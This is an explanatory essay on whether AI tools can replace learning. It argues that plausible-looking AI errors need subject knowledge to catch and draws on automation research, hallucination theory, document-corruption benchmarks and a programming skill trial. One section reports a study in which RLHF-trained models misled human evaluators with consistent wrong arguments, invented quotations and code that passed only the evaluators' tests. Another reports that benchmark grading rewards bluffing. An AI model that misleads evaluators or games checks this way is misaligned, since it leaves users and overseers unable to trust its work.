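# Can AI tools replace learning? Errors that look correct, and who can catch them

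## The claim that AI makes learning unnecessary, and the objection to it

Artificial intelligence tools such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, answer questions, draft contracts, write computer programs and suggest diagnoses for people who could not do these things themselves. Some technology executives have concluded that people no longer need to study the underlying subjects. Teachers, philosophers and other technologists object that the tools make some mistakes that look exactly like correct work, and that a person who never studied the subject cannot tell the two apart.

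Most of these tools rest on a language model, a program that predicts which words are likely to follow the words so far. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers until its predictions come close to what people actually wrote in an enormous body of text, then train it further to give useful answers. To answer a question, the program predicts a word (or a piece of one), adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many products also add web search or let the model run the code it writes. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, compares a model to a doctor who has never touched a body and has learned from millions of patient reports how a diagnosis usually sounds. He also argues that a model cannot check its output against the world at all, which fits a model on its own better than a product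 that searches for sources or runs tests. It is harder to dispute his narrower point that readers tend to take fluent prose as a sign of truth, and that a model's prose is fluent whether or not the content is right.

A plausible error is a mistake in AI output that looks correct, so finding it takes knowledge or an outside check. Hallucinations, the best-known kind, are false content presented as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. Verification means checking an output against something independent, such as a source, a test, a proof or one's own work.

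People often skip that step. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, or to overlook what the machine did not flag, automation bias. A driver who follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign makes the first mistake, and a writer who leaves "form" in place of "from" because the spell-checker didn't underline it makes the second. Following AI advice when it is wrong is called overreliance.

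### Three claims and the people who make them

The claim that AI makes learning unnecessary can mean that nobody needs to know facts, because a model can supply them on demand. It can also mean that nobody needs to learn skills such as programming, law or medicine, because a model can do the work, or that schools are unnecessary, because a model could take over their teaching. The objection about plausible errors applies to the claims about facts and skills. It mostly doesn't apply to AI teaching, because a student who learns anatomy from a chatbot has still learned anatomy and can use that knowledge to catch the chatbot's mistakes.

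In an episode of the *Moonshots* podcast of January 6, 2026, the host Peter Diamandis suggests to Elon Musk that people should not go to medical school. "Yes. Pointless," Musk replies in the transcript published by The Singju Post (2026), adding that the same applies to any form of education, unless people go for the company of others. He argues that doctors take a very long time to train, their knowledge goes out of date, and they make mistakes, while Tesla's humanoid robot will outperform the best surgeons in about three years. Earlier in the conversation, he described AI as an infinitely patient individual teacher, but said that the pupil must still want to learn. These two ideas are hard to reconcile, because if nobody will need medical knowledge, there is little reason for AI to teach it. Fortune (2026), reporting on the interview, contrasted Musk's timeline with Bill Gates's view that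 no expert can know whether AI will replace workers in one year or ten.

Executives have been blunter about programming. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says kids shouldn't learn to code* covers a talk that Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024. Huang said that for 10 to 15 years almost anyone on such a stage would have called it vital for young people to learn computer science, but he thought nearly the opposite. In the wording Nvidia published, he said the industry's job was to make technologies "that nobody has to program", with ordinary human language as the programming language.

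Amjad Masad, who runs Replit, a company whose product builds apps with AI, went further in late March 2025. He wrote on X, "I no longer think you should learn to code", according to Slashdot's *'No Longer Think You Should Learn To Code'*. In a clip described in NDTV's *Replit CEO Explains Why Learning To Code Is Pointless In AI Era*, he says that if AI agents keep improving until they write all code, learning to code "would be a waste of time", though others may predict differently. He still advises people to learn how to think, break down problems and communicate clearly, as Agarwal (2025) reports in *I no longer think one should learn to code*. In an undated interview with Every, apparently an earlier one, he said that programming skills matter more in an AI-driven world and that he wanted his own children to learn them.

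The claim about facts is older than AI, and executives seldom state it outright. Roy Lee, who runs the AI start-up Cluely, comes close. Columbia University suspended him after he made a tool to help software engineers cheat in job interviews. In Cluely's manifesto, which Fortune (2026) quotes in an article on teachers' worries about students' reasoning, he admits that his product is "cheating" but says the calculator, spell-check and Google were too.

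Huang, Masad, Musk and Lee all sell AI or the hardware for it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who gave the best-known reply, has an interest on the other side because his company offers courses in AI and programming. In *Learn the Language of Software*, Ng (2025) predicts that people will come to see the advice against learning to code as "some of the worst career advice ever given". He recalls that the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon predicted in the 1960s that programmers would become extinct, just as keyboards were replacing punch cards and making the job easier. Each later step made it easier again, and Ng thinks that more people should code as a result. He also describes using an image generator to make artwork for one of his courses. A collaborator who had studied art history could ask for a particular style, palette and influence and got what he wanted, while Ng lacked the vocabulary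 and got worse pictures.

The history is weaker evidence than the story. Simon's mistake does not show that today's forecasters are also mistaken, because a keyboard still needed a programmer to use it. The story illustrates that knowing a field helps a person ask for the right thing, which would be true even if AI never made an error. The objection about plausible errors is a separate argument about what happens after the AI answers.

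### The objection in four premises

The philosopher Anna Strasser, in *Why a careless use of AI tools*, gives a version of it for education. Language models are unreliable, she argues, their answers sound convincing, and verifying them "presupposes a certain level of expertise, which beginners still lack". With the question of second opinions added, the argument has four premises:

1. AI outputs are sometimes wrong.
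2. Some of the wrong ones show no sign of it.
3. Finding those takes the knowledge that learning the subject would have given.
4. A second checker who leans on a similar model tends to miss the same ones.

If all four are true, a person who hasn't learned the subject and hands the work to an AI tool will sometimes pass on a wrong result unknowingly. Asking another AI tool, or a colleague who asks one, will not reliably help. So somebody who has learned the subject has to check the result before anyone depends on it, though the argument does not require everybody to learn the subject.

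A school problem shows how a wrong answer can look correct. A car drives out along a road at 60 km/h and returns at 40 km/h, and the task is to find its average speed. If the road is 120 km long, the drive out takes 2 hours and the drive back takes 3, so the car covers 240 km in 5 hours, an average of 48 km/h. The length of the road doesn't affect the result, because the total time grows in proportion to the distance. The wrong answer, 50 km/h, looks right because it lies halfway between the two speeds, has the correct units, and comes from correct arithmetic, (60 + 40) / 2. It would be right if the car spent equal time at each speed, but the car spends longer at the lower one.

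Current AI models can do this sum, and I use it here only because all its parts are visible. Rereading "50" more carefully won't reveal the error. The person would recognize it if they knew that average speed means total distance divided by total time, but that is exactly the part of the subject they skipped. A friend who checks the answer by averaging 60 and 40 will wrongly confirm it. However, if the driver had reset the car's trip computer before setting off, it would show 48 at the end, and reading a display takes no knowledge of the subject.

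So the argument can break in several places. If models were never wrong, or so seldom that nobody need care, there would be nothing to catch. If every error showed, novices could simply wait for the signs. Kiron Ravindran, in *Is AI Creating Incompetent Experts?*, draws the contrast with older tools: when a GPS fails you know that you are lost, whereas invented analysis in a field you don't understand goes unnoticed. (The contrast is a little too clean, as anyone knows who has driven confidently to the wrong village of the right name.)

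The premise about knowledge fails wherever something like the trip computer exists. If running a test or opening the cited source would expose the error, people need to learn how to check, which takes much less learning than law or medicine. Ravindran concedes part of this. He sorts AI use by the user's expertise and by whether the task has an answer that someone can look up or test. A student with a physics problem is in what he calls the "checkable zone", though the student may still miss the concept. His "danger zone" is for novices with tasks that call for judgment, such as a junior analyst assessing an unfamiliar industry. Comparing the answers of two models could also catch many of the errors an expert would catch, if the models erred in different places.

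All four premises are matters of degree, so the practical question is how many errors get through. In an invented example, a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and the person checking them has a miss rate of one half, so he accepts five of the wrong answers and they reach the client. A second checker who also misses half, but independently of the first, would reduce the number to two or three. If the second checker misses exactly the same errors as the first, all five still reach the client. When two checkers share errors more often than they would by chance, their errors are correlated, and whether a second AI opinion is useful depends largely on how strong that correlation is.

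Supporters of this argument also tend to overlook that it shows knowledge is necessary for finding some errors but doesn't show that it is sufficient. Necessity is enough to answer anyone who says that nobody needs to learn. But experts miss errors too, and a reviewer who overrules correct answers can leave the result worse than the model's own. The advice to learn the subject and then check the AI's work therefore needs separate evidence, as does the assumption that people who use AI for their work skip the learning. One piece of evidence for that assumption is a trial by the AI company Anthropic, which the software engineer Addy Osmani describes in *Don't Outsource the Learning*. Programmers who worked with AI averaged 50% on a later quiz, against 67% for those who worked without it.

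### Older versions of the argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described much of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a plant because they regard the human operator as unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

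That job requires skills that operators lose when automation does the work for them. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Skills fade without practice, which is called deskilling, so a once experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may now be an inexperienced one. The problem is worse because people take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

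Bainbridge also saw that newcomers have a different problem. She argued that knowledge of how a process behaves "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness", and that people who get it from classroom theory alone will understand little of it and remember less. The automated plants of her day worked partly because former manual operators were minding them. Later generations would lack those operators' skills because they would have missed skill formation, the process of gaining an ability in the first place. A student who has used AI from the start is in the same situation.

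Her remarks on monitoring describe something close to what people now call automation bias. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Operators also stop monitoring effectively once a system has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it, so that the readings look normal until the trouble is beyond control.

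Bainbridge also raised a problem for both sides of the present debate. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge those decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Anyone who proposes expert review of AI must likewise explain whose judgment should prevail when an expert disagrees with a model that outperforms them. But most AI use allows more time for review. Her operators could not follow the computer's decisions in real time and might have only minutes to respond, whereas a lawyer with a doubtful contract can take the afternoon and look things up.

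American educators were already debating whether looking things up is enough. In *'You Can Always Look It Up' ... Or Can You?*, published by the American Federation of Teachers, Hirsch (2000) disputed the view that pupils who pursue a few projects in depth will pick up the facts they need and acquire all-purpose skills such as analysing and problem solving. He argued that new information always comes "embedded in a mountain of knowledge". His example is a passage on how long people have used cotton. To understand that one new fact, a reader must already know some geography, history and agriculture, including that the Indus Valley is thousands of miles from Peru.

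The psychologist Daniel Willingham gave Education Week (2016) a more everyday example: "I got a puppy. My landlord is really angry." The sentences don't state the connection, so to understand them a reader must already know that puppies can damage carpets and that landlords object to this.

The argument also applies to answers from a language model, because they are texts too. But a chatbot, unlike an encyclopedia, can explain the puppy example to anyone who asks. That removes much of the difficulty Hirsch and Willingham describe, and it is probably the best reason to take AI tutors seriously. It helps less with verification, because the reader has to notice that something is missing before asking, and the explanation then comes from the same model as the answer.

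### The case for relying on AI anyway

People constantly depend on things they could not check, as airline passengers depend on the stress calculations for the wing. According to Ravindran, the philosopher Andy Clark regards generative AI as the latest in a series of "extended minds" that includes writing, calculators and search engines. Musk similarly says that buildings full of clerks once did calculations by hand, and that today nobody would want even one cell of a spreadsheet done that way. He also says nobody would choose an eye surgeon with a hand-held laser over the machine.

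People have good reason to trust calculators, aircraft and surgical lasers. A calculator gets the same sum right every time, and engineers and regulators test aircraft and surgical lasers before the public uses them, so passengers can rely on the judgment of people who were able to check. A model's answer to a new question about a particular lease has usually had no such check, however good the model is on average. The comparison therefore supports relying on AI where someone competent has done the checking, but gives much less support for relying on it in other cases.

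An argument from accuracy is harder for the critics to answer. Strasser herself grants that AI can far surpass what a learner produces. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a novice working alone would answer 60 questions in 100 correctly and the model answers 90. A novice who accepts every answer from the model will never find its 10 errors, but he still gets 30 more answers right than he would alone. On this argument, all four premises are true but give the novice no reason to avoid AI. The argument works as long as the errors are about equally serious. One wrong dose may outweigh a great many right answers. A person who knows he can't answer a question himself might also have asked a pharmacist, whereas a fluent answer gives him no reason to. For someone who can't reach a pharmacist, doctor or lawyer, the model is usually the better choice.

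Finally, a society may need only some experts. Most people get by without knowing medicine because others know it. On this view, most people could practise delegation, handing a whole task to an AI system and receiving the finished product, while a smaller number of specialists check what matters. The four premises don't rule this out, and it seems right as an answer to "must everyone learn to code?"

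This leaves open where the specialists come from. They began as juniors, doing the routine work that AI now does. Ravindran quotes the management scholar Peter Cappelli's complaint that every employer wants someone with three years' experience but none wants to provide it. Employers could pay for the practice that the work no longer provides. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. She expected this practice to cost the most for the most successful systems, whose operators would rarely need to step in.

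## How language models produce errors that look correct

The first two premises of the objection are about the models: they are sometimes wrong, and some of their errors show no sign of it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a small example. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong, with dates from 2002 to 2007. (He finished it in 2001.)

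A reader who sees only one of these answers cannot tell whether it is right, because "15 June" would look the same if it were Kalai's birthday.

### Learning the form without the fact

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Nearly all of the training text helps it learn the form of an answer. Thousands of biographies and obituaries show how to write a sentence about a birthday, and every date shows what a date looks like. But only sentences about Adam Kalai can help the model learn his birthday, and there may be one of those or none. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the Nature version of their work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that facts without repeated support in the training text lead to unavoidable errors, while recurring regularities such as grammar do not. A model can therefore produce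 the form of an answer even when it lacks the fact.

The 2025 paper backs this up with a theorem that links two tasks: writing statements, and sorting statements into valid ones and errors. For the sorting task, imagine a pile that is half valid statements from the training text and half plausible errors picked at random. A language model can sort the pile because it gives every statement a probability. If E is the number of possible errors, the rule is to accept a statement when its probability exceeds 1/E and to reject it otherwise. Then

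error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is: it is the gap between how often the model's own output clears the threshold and how often real text does. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions simply by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

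If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, one date is right and 364 are wrong. With no information, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so when the model is used to sort valid statements from errors, it rejects every date, including the right one. It classifies all the errors correctly but gets all the valid statements wrong, and these make up half the pile, so its error rate in sorting is 1/2. No date clears the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate in writing of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Counting also gives 99.7%, since a random date is wrong 364 times in 365.

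For a single birthday, the theorem adds nothing to common sense. It is useful because it covers any kind of statement and any model that developers fit to a body of text, even one that doesn't generate text word by word. A well-calibrated model will write errors wherever valid statements are hard to tell from errors. The theorem sets no minimum error rate where the two are easy to tell apart, as with spelling, and current models rarely misspell words.

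The number of missing facts depends on the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate it with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts correction terms, which shrink as the text grows. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, they lower the 20% to about 18%. Models seldom get famous facts wrong, such as Einstein's birthday, because the training text repeats them.

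Language models would produce these errors even if every sentence in their training text were true. Real training text also contains many falsehoods, and models repeat some of them.

The theorem applies only to models that match their training text. Anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a database of answers with a calculator and a rule to say "I don't know" to everything else. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, from 2024, defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the kind of documents the model learned from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that all the training text is valid.

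Language models can make errors even when they aren't missing any facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It reads text in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the right answer, 1. Better models can remove errors of this kind, but reasoning alone can't produce a stranger's birthday, which requires a source.

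### Grading that rewards a guess

When a model lacks a fact, it could say "I don't know", the one warning that a complete novice can understand. Developers can encourage this answer in the later stages of training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, usually discourage it. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave credit for correct results but no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

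Suppose a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. Under plain accuracy grading, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, so guessing is worth 0.3 points on average and abstaining is worth nothing. Guessing would pay even at a 1% chance. Now let a wrong answer cost 3 points. The guess is worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, and abstaining is better. With this penalty, guessing breaks even at 75%, since 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. In general, a test that wants answers only above a confidence of t should charge t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

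Several national exams deduct marks for wrong answers or used to, including India's JEE and the older American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to do the same, and to state in each question's instructions how confident a model should be before answering. They think a separate test for hallucinations would do little good while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. Web search reduces hallucinations but doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than a blank when the search finds nothing.

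OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for a general audience, states that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which trains models and publishes their benchmark scores, so they are criticizing a practice their employer takes part in. They prove that guessing maximizes the score, but the proof can't show how much of the guessing in current products comes from benchmarks. Customers may also like confident answers, which would give developers another reason to prefer them.

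### Training on approval

Much of the later training uses people's opinions directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate a model's outputs or choose the better of two. Developers train a second model to predict those judgments, then adjust the original model until its outputs score well with the second. If people approve of answers that look correct but aren't, this training makes the model more likely to produce such answers.

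Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

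For the reading questions, the researchers tried two training signals, one from people's judgments of similar answers and one from people's general preferences among chatbot responses. They had too few human judgments for programming, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

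| Task and training signal | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Miss rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators' miss rate, the share of wrong outputs they accepted, rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. In the first row, they did worse than if they had picked between the two answers at random. Their approval of the outputs rose by 6 to 14 points, while the outputs were hardly more correct than before.

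After RLHF, the evaluators worked at least as hard, spending slightly longer on the programs and writing slightly more tests, but the errors had changed. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards the arguments were consistent, and in one case the model invented quotations full of statistics, which an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. Wrong programs became harder to read and tended to pass every test the evaluators wrote, much as wrong patches can pass a real project's tests. One program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before RLHF had passed 58.3% of the full set but typically failed the evaluators' first test.

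In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these results and concluded that major bugs may account for much of them. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. In *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a forum version of the critique, they still say that the incentive clearly exists in theory and that the problem has occurred in practice. If they are right about the bugs, the table still shows how badly competent people can do at catching errors that training has made more convincing, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary training produces such errors. The models were also small and are now old.

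These errors are all accidental, in that no developer wanted them. Errors that someone plants on purpose, or that a model produces to deceive, are a separate problem.

### Damage that builds up over many edits

Errors are easier to miss in delegated work than in a single answer, because the user gets back a whole document and may look only at the part that was supposed to change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper, tests delegated editing with a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. The benchmark covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, crystallography files, subtitles, sheet music and Python code. Each of its 310 work environments contains a real document from the web, 5 to 10 editing tasks, and some related files that the model doesn't need.

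Grading edits usually requires someone to prepare the correct result in advance. The researchers avoided this by pairing every edit with its reverse. In one task, the model splits the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organization, into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a fresh session, the model merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original. Each simulation ran ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, each starting from the previous one's output. A model could also score perfectly by returning the document unchanged, so the researchers checked that the models had attempted the edits.

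To compare the final document with the original, they wrote a separate program for each kind of document. The one for recipes bases 40% of the score on ingredients, 40% on steps and 20% on tips. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score sharply, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms has no effect. They also tried general-purpose measures of similarity, including a strong language model as judge, but these accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores.

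All 19 models damaged the documents. After 20 edits, the average loss was about 50% across all models and about 25% for the three best. The table's last column shows how much would remain if every round trip destroyed the same fraction as the first.

| Model | Kept after 2 edits | Kept after 10 | Kept after 20 | Simple compounding to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
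| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |

A short trial is therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform over many edits. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but nearly 16 points apart after 20. Assuming that each further pair of edits loses the same proportion as the first pair overestimates the loss for all five models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that assumption predicts 0.968 to the tenth power, or about 72%, after 20 edits, but the model kept 80.9%.

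One likely reason is that the damage is uneven. If three quarters of the documents came through every round trip intact and the rest lost 12.8% of what remained each time, the average would be 96.8% after the first round trip and about 81% after the tenth, close to Gemini's actual figures. The real losses were more sudden. Laban and colleagues found that round trips that lost at least 10 points caused about 80% of the total damage. By the end, 38% of Gemini's runs had included at least one such drop. Someone who tries the tool on a few documents could easily see only good results.

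Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a user may notice because the document gets shorter. The damage from the strongest models was mostly corruption, meaning the content was still there but wrong. This is harder to notice, because a ledger with a wrong amount in it still looks normal.

Python was the only field where most models met the researchers' standard for readiness, a score of at least 98% after 20 edits. Of the 19 models, 17 completed the Python workflows without loss. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro met the standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models also did relatively well on database files, and worse on recipes, fiction, earnings statements and music notation. The researchers connect this with earlier findings that models do best in fields where a program can check the answer, which lets developers train them directly on correctness. If that's the explanation, software gives an unusually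 favourable view of AI, and many of the people who make predictions about AI work in software.

Four OpenAI models did worse when the researchers let them read files, write files and execute code. After 20 edits, they scored an average of 6 points lower than without these tools, although GPT 5.4 lost only 3. With tools, the models had to process two to five times as much text. They could have used code to change one line and leave the rest alone, but they often rewrote whole files because the tasks required judgment as well as computation. Scores were also lower on longer documents. GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (the chunks in which models read text) but only 59.9% of those ten times as long. Removing the irrelevant files raised its score on the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%. In runs of 100 edits, the models kept damaging the documents throughout, though more slowly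 as the edits went on.

The work was simulated, however, and no person looked at the document between edits. Real users also don't usually ask for a ledger to go back and forth ten times. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), published in May after the paper had drawn attention, calls the benchmark a stress test that doesn't measure task success or user satisfaction. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialized tools, and that the researchers' own tool setup was simple. These points are reasonable, but the note gives no figures for how much such systems help. In other ways, the test was easier than real work, since the documents were short and the instructions complete.

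Models are also improving fast. GPT 4o kept 14.7% after 20 edits, while GPT 5.4, which OpenAI released 16 months after the tested version of GPT 4o, kept 71.5%. Newer models have come out since, but their DELEGATE-52 scores don't appear to be public. The 25% figure therefore describes the best models of early 2026 under hard conditions, and today's could well do better.

### Fewer errors, or errors that are easier to see

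Recent figures for factual questions depend heavily on how the test counts answers. The website Live in the Future reports 2026 results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, in which GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. Since these figures add up to more than 100%, the rate is probably the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right; it mostly declined to answer the rest. That would mean about 37 wrong answers in every 100 questions. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 3, GPT-5.5 would score about −54 per 100 questions, while a program that always says "I don't know" would score zero.

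Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 36%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50%. By the same interpretation, Claude declined to answer most of the questions it could not answer correctly. These figures are second-hand, and newer models exist. They also come from hard questions, as a leading model's score of 57% suggests, so they don't imply 37 errors in 100 everyday requests. They do show that a model can be highly accurate and still bluff most of the time when it doesn't know the answer, as we would expect from the argument about grading.

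Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that models may hallucinate less than they used to, but that their remaining mistakes come in polished, confident language. Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist who also runs the technology side of an AI company, tells Axios that the systems are "plausibility engines" and that their makers optimize for goals such as speed and user satisfaction. Even people who write about AI miss these mistakes. The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality. As with the invented court cases that have embarrassed lawyers, anyone can look for the source of these quotations, but nothing in the wording shows that they need to.

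A lower error rate does not guarantee that fewer errors get past the reader. Suppose an older model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, and half of the mistakes are so odd that a reader with no special knowledge spots them. The other ten get through. A newer model gets only 10 wrong, but the mistakes are subtler and the same reader spots one, so nine get through. The error rate has halved, but the reader is barely better off. He also now catches one mistake in every hundred answers instead of ten, so he has good reason to think that checking has become a waste of time.

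## What people learn when AI does the task

A person who can't catch a model's mistakes today might learn to after a few months of working with it. Apprentices learn a trade partly by watching, and people who use an AI tool see finished work all day and can ask it to explain any part. If this were enough to teach them the subject, the objection about plausible errors would apply only to beginners, and only temporarily. Researchers have tested this by letting people use AI for a task and then examining them without it.

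### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the programming trial mentioned earlier. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells an AI coding assistant, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. They recruited 52 programmers who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic's summary describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

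Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks: writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and fetching records and handling a missing one. All of them had written instructions and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the complete, correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, with 14 questions worth 27 points on finding faults in code, working out what code does, and the ideas behind the library. The participants knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers had also told them to work as fast as they could.

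The averages were about 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, although both the paper and Anthropic's summary write it as "17%". The actual gap may be slightly smaller, because the paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, and a chart in the summary shows the group without AI at about 65%.

Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. Here it was 0.738, so the spread was about 5.6 points (4.15 / 0.738). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the group without AI would beat a random AI user about 70% of the time. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.01), but because each group had only 26 people, a rough calculation puts the true difference anywhere from 1 to 7 points out of 27.

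In return, the AI users finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. All of them finished, whereas four people without AI ran out of time on the second task. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, partly because the others got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. The main study added syntax hints, which removed one advantage of using AI.

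The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions, which matter most here because debugging means finding out what is wrong with code and why. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but their explanation is plausible. The typical person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Fixing some of those errors taught people what the quiz covered. For example, Trio programs use functions that can pause while others run, and anyone who forgets the word "await" in front of one gets a warning and finds that the function never ran. A programmer who has tracked down the cause of that warning once will recognize the fault in someone else's code. The assistant's code usually worked the first time, so its users missed this practice, as Bainbridge's operators did.

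The trial did not directly test whether people can catch an AI's mistakes, since nobody had to review a faulty solution from the assistant. At work, a programmer could also run the code, which exposes many faults. Nobody took the quiz before the tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the AI group's 50% score came from the session and how much of it a regular Python user would have earned anyway.

### The people who asked for explanations

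Scores within the AI group varied widely. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| What they did with the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
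| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged 33%. The 12 in the top three averaged 69%, which is about what people scored without AI, but that isn't enough to conclude that AI does no harm to those who ask for explanations.

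But people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, and Anthropic makes no claim that the patterns caused the scores. Perhaps the more skilled or more curious programmers were the ones who asked questions. In an invented example, the group without AI also has a curious half, averaging 80%, and a less curious half, averaging 52%, for an overall average of 66%. The curious AI users, at 69%, would then be 11 points behind the curious people without AI, and the less curious AI users would be 19 points behind their counterparts. AI would have lowered scores in both groups, even though the curious users look unharmed in the table.

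The bottom row has the same problem, because people who were already lost had more reason to keep asking for help. Still, these four people asked the AI to check its work more than anyone else did, and they took the longest and learned the least. That casts some doubt on the idea that a novice can verify AI work this way.

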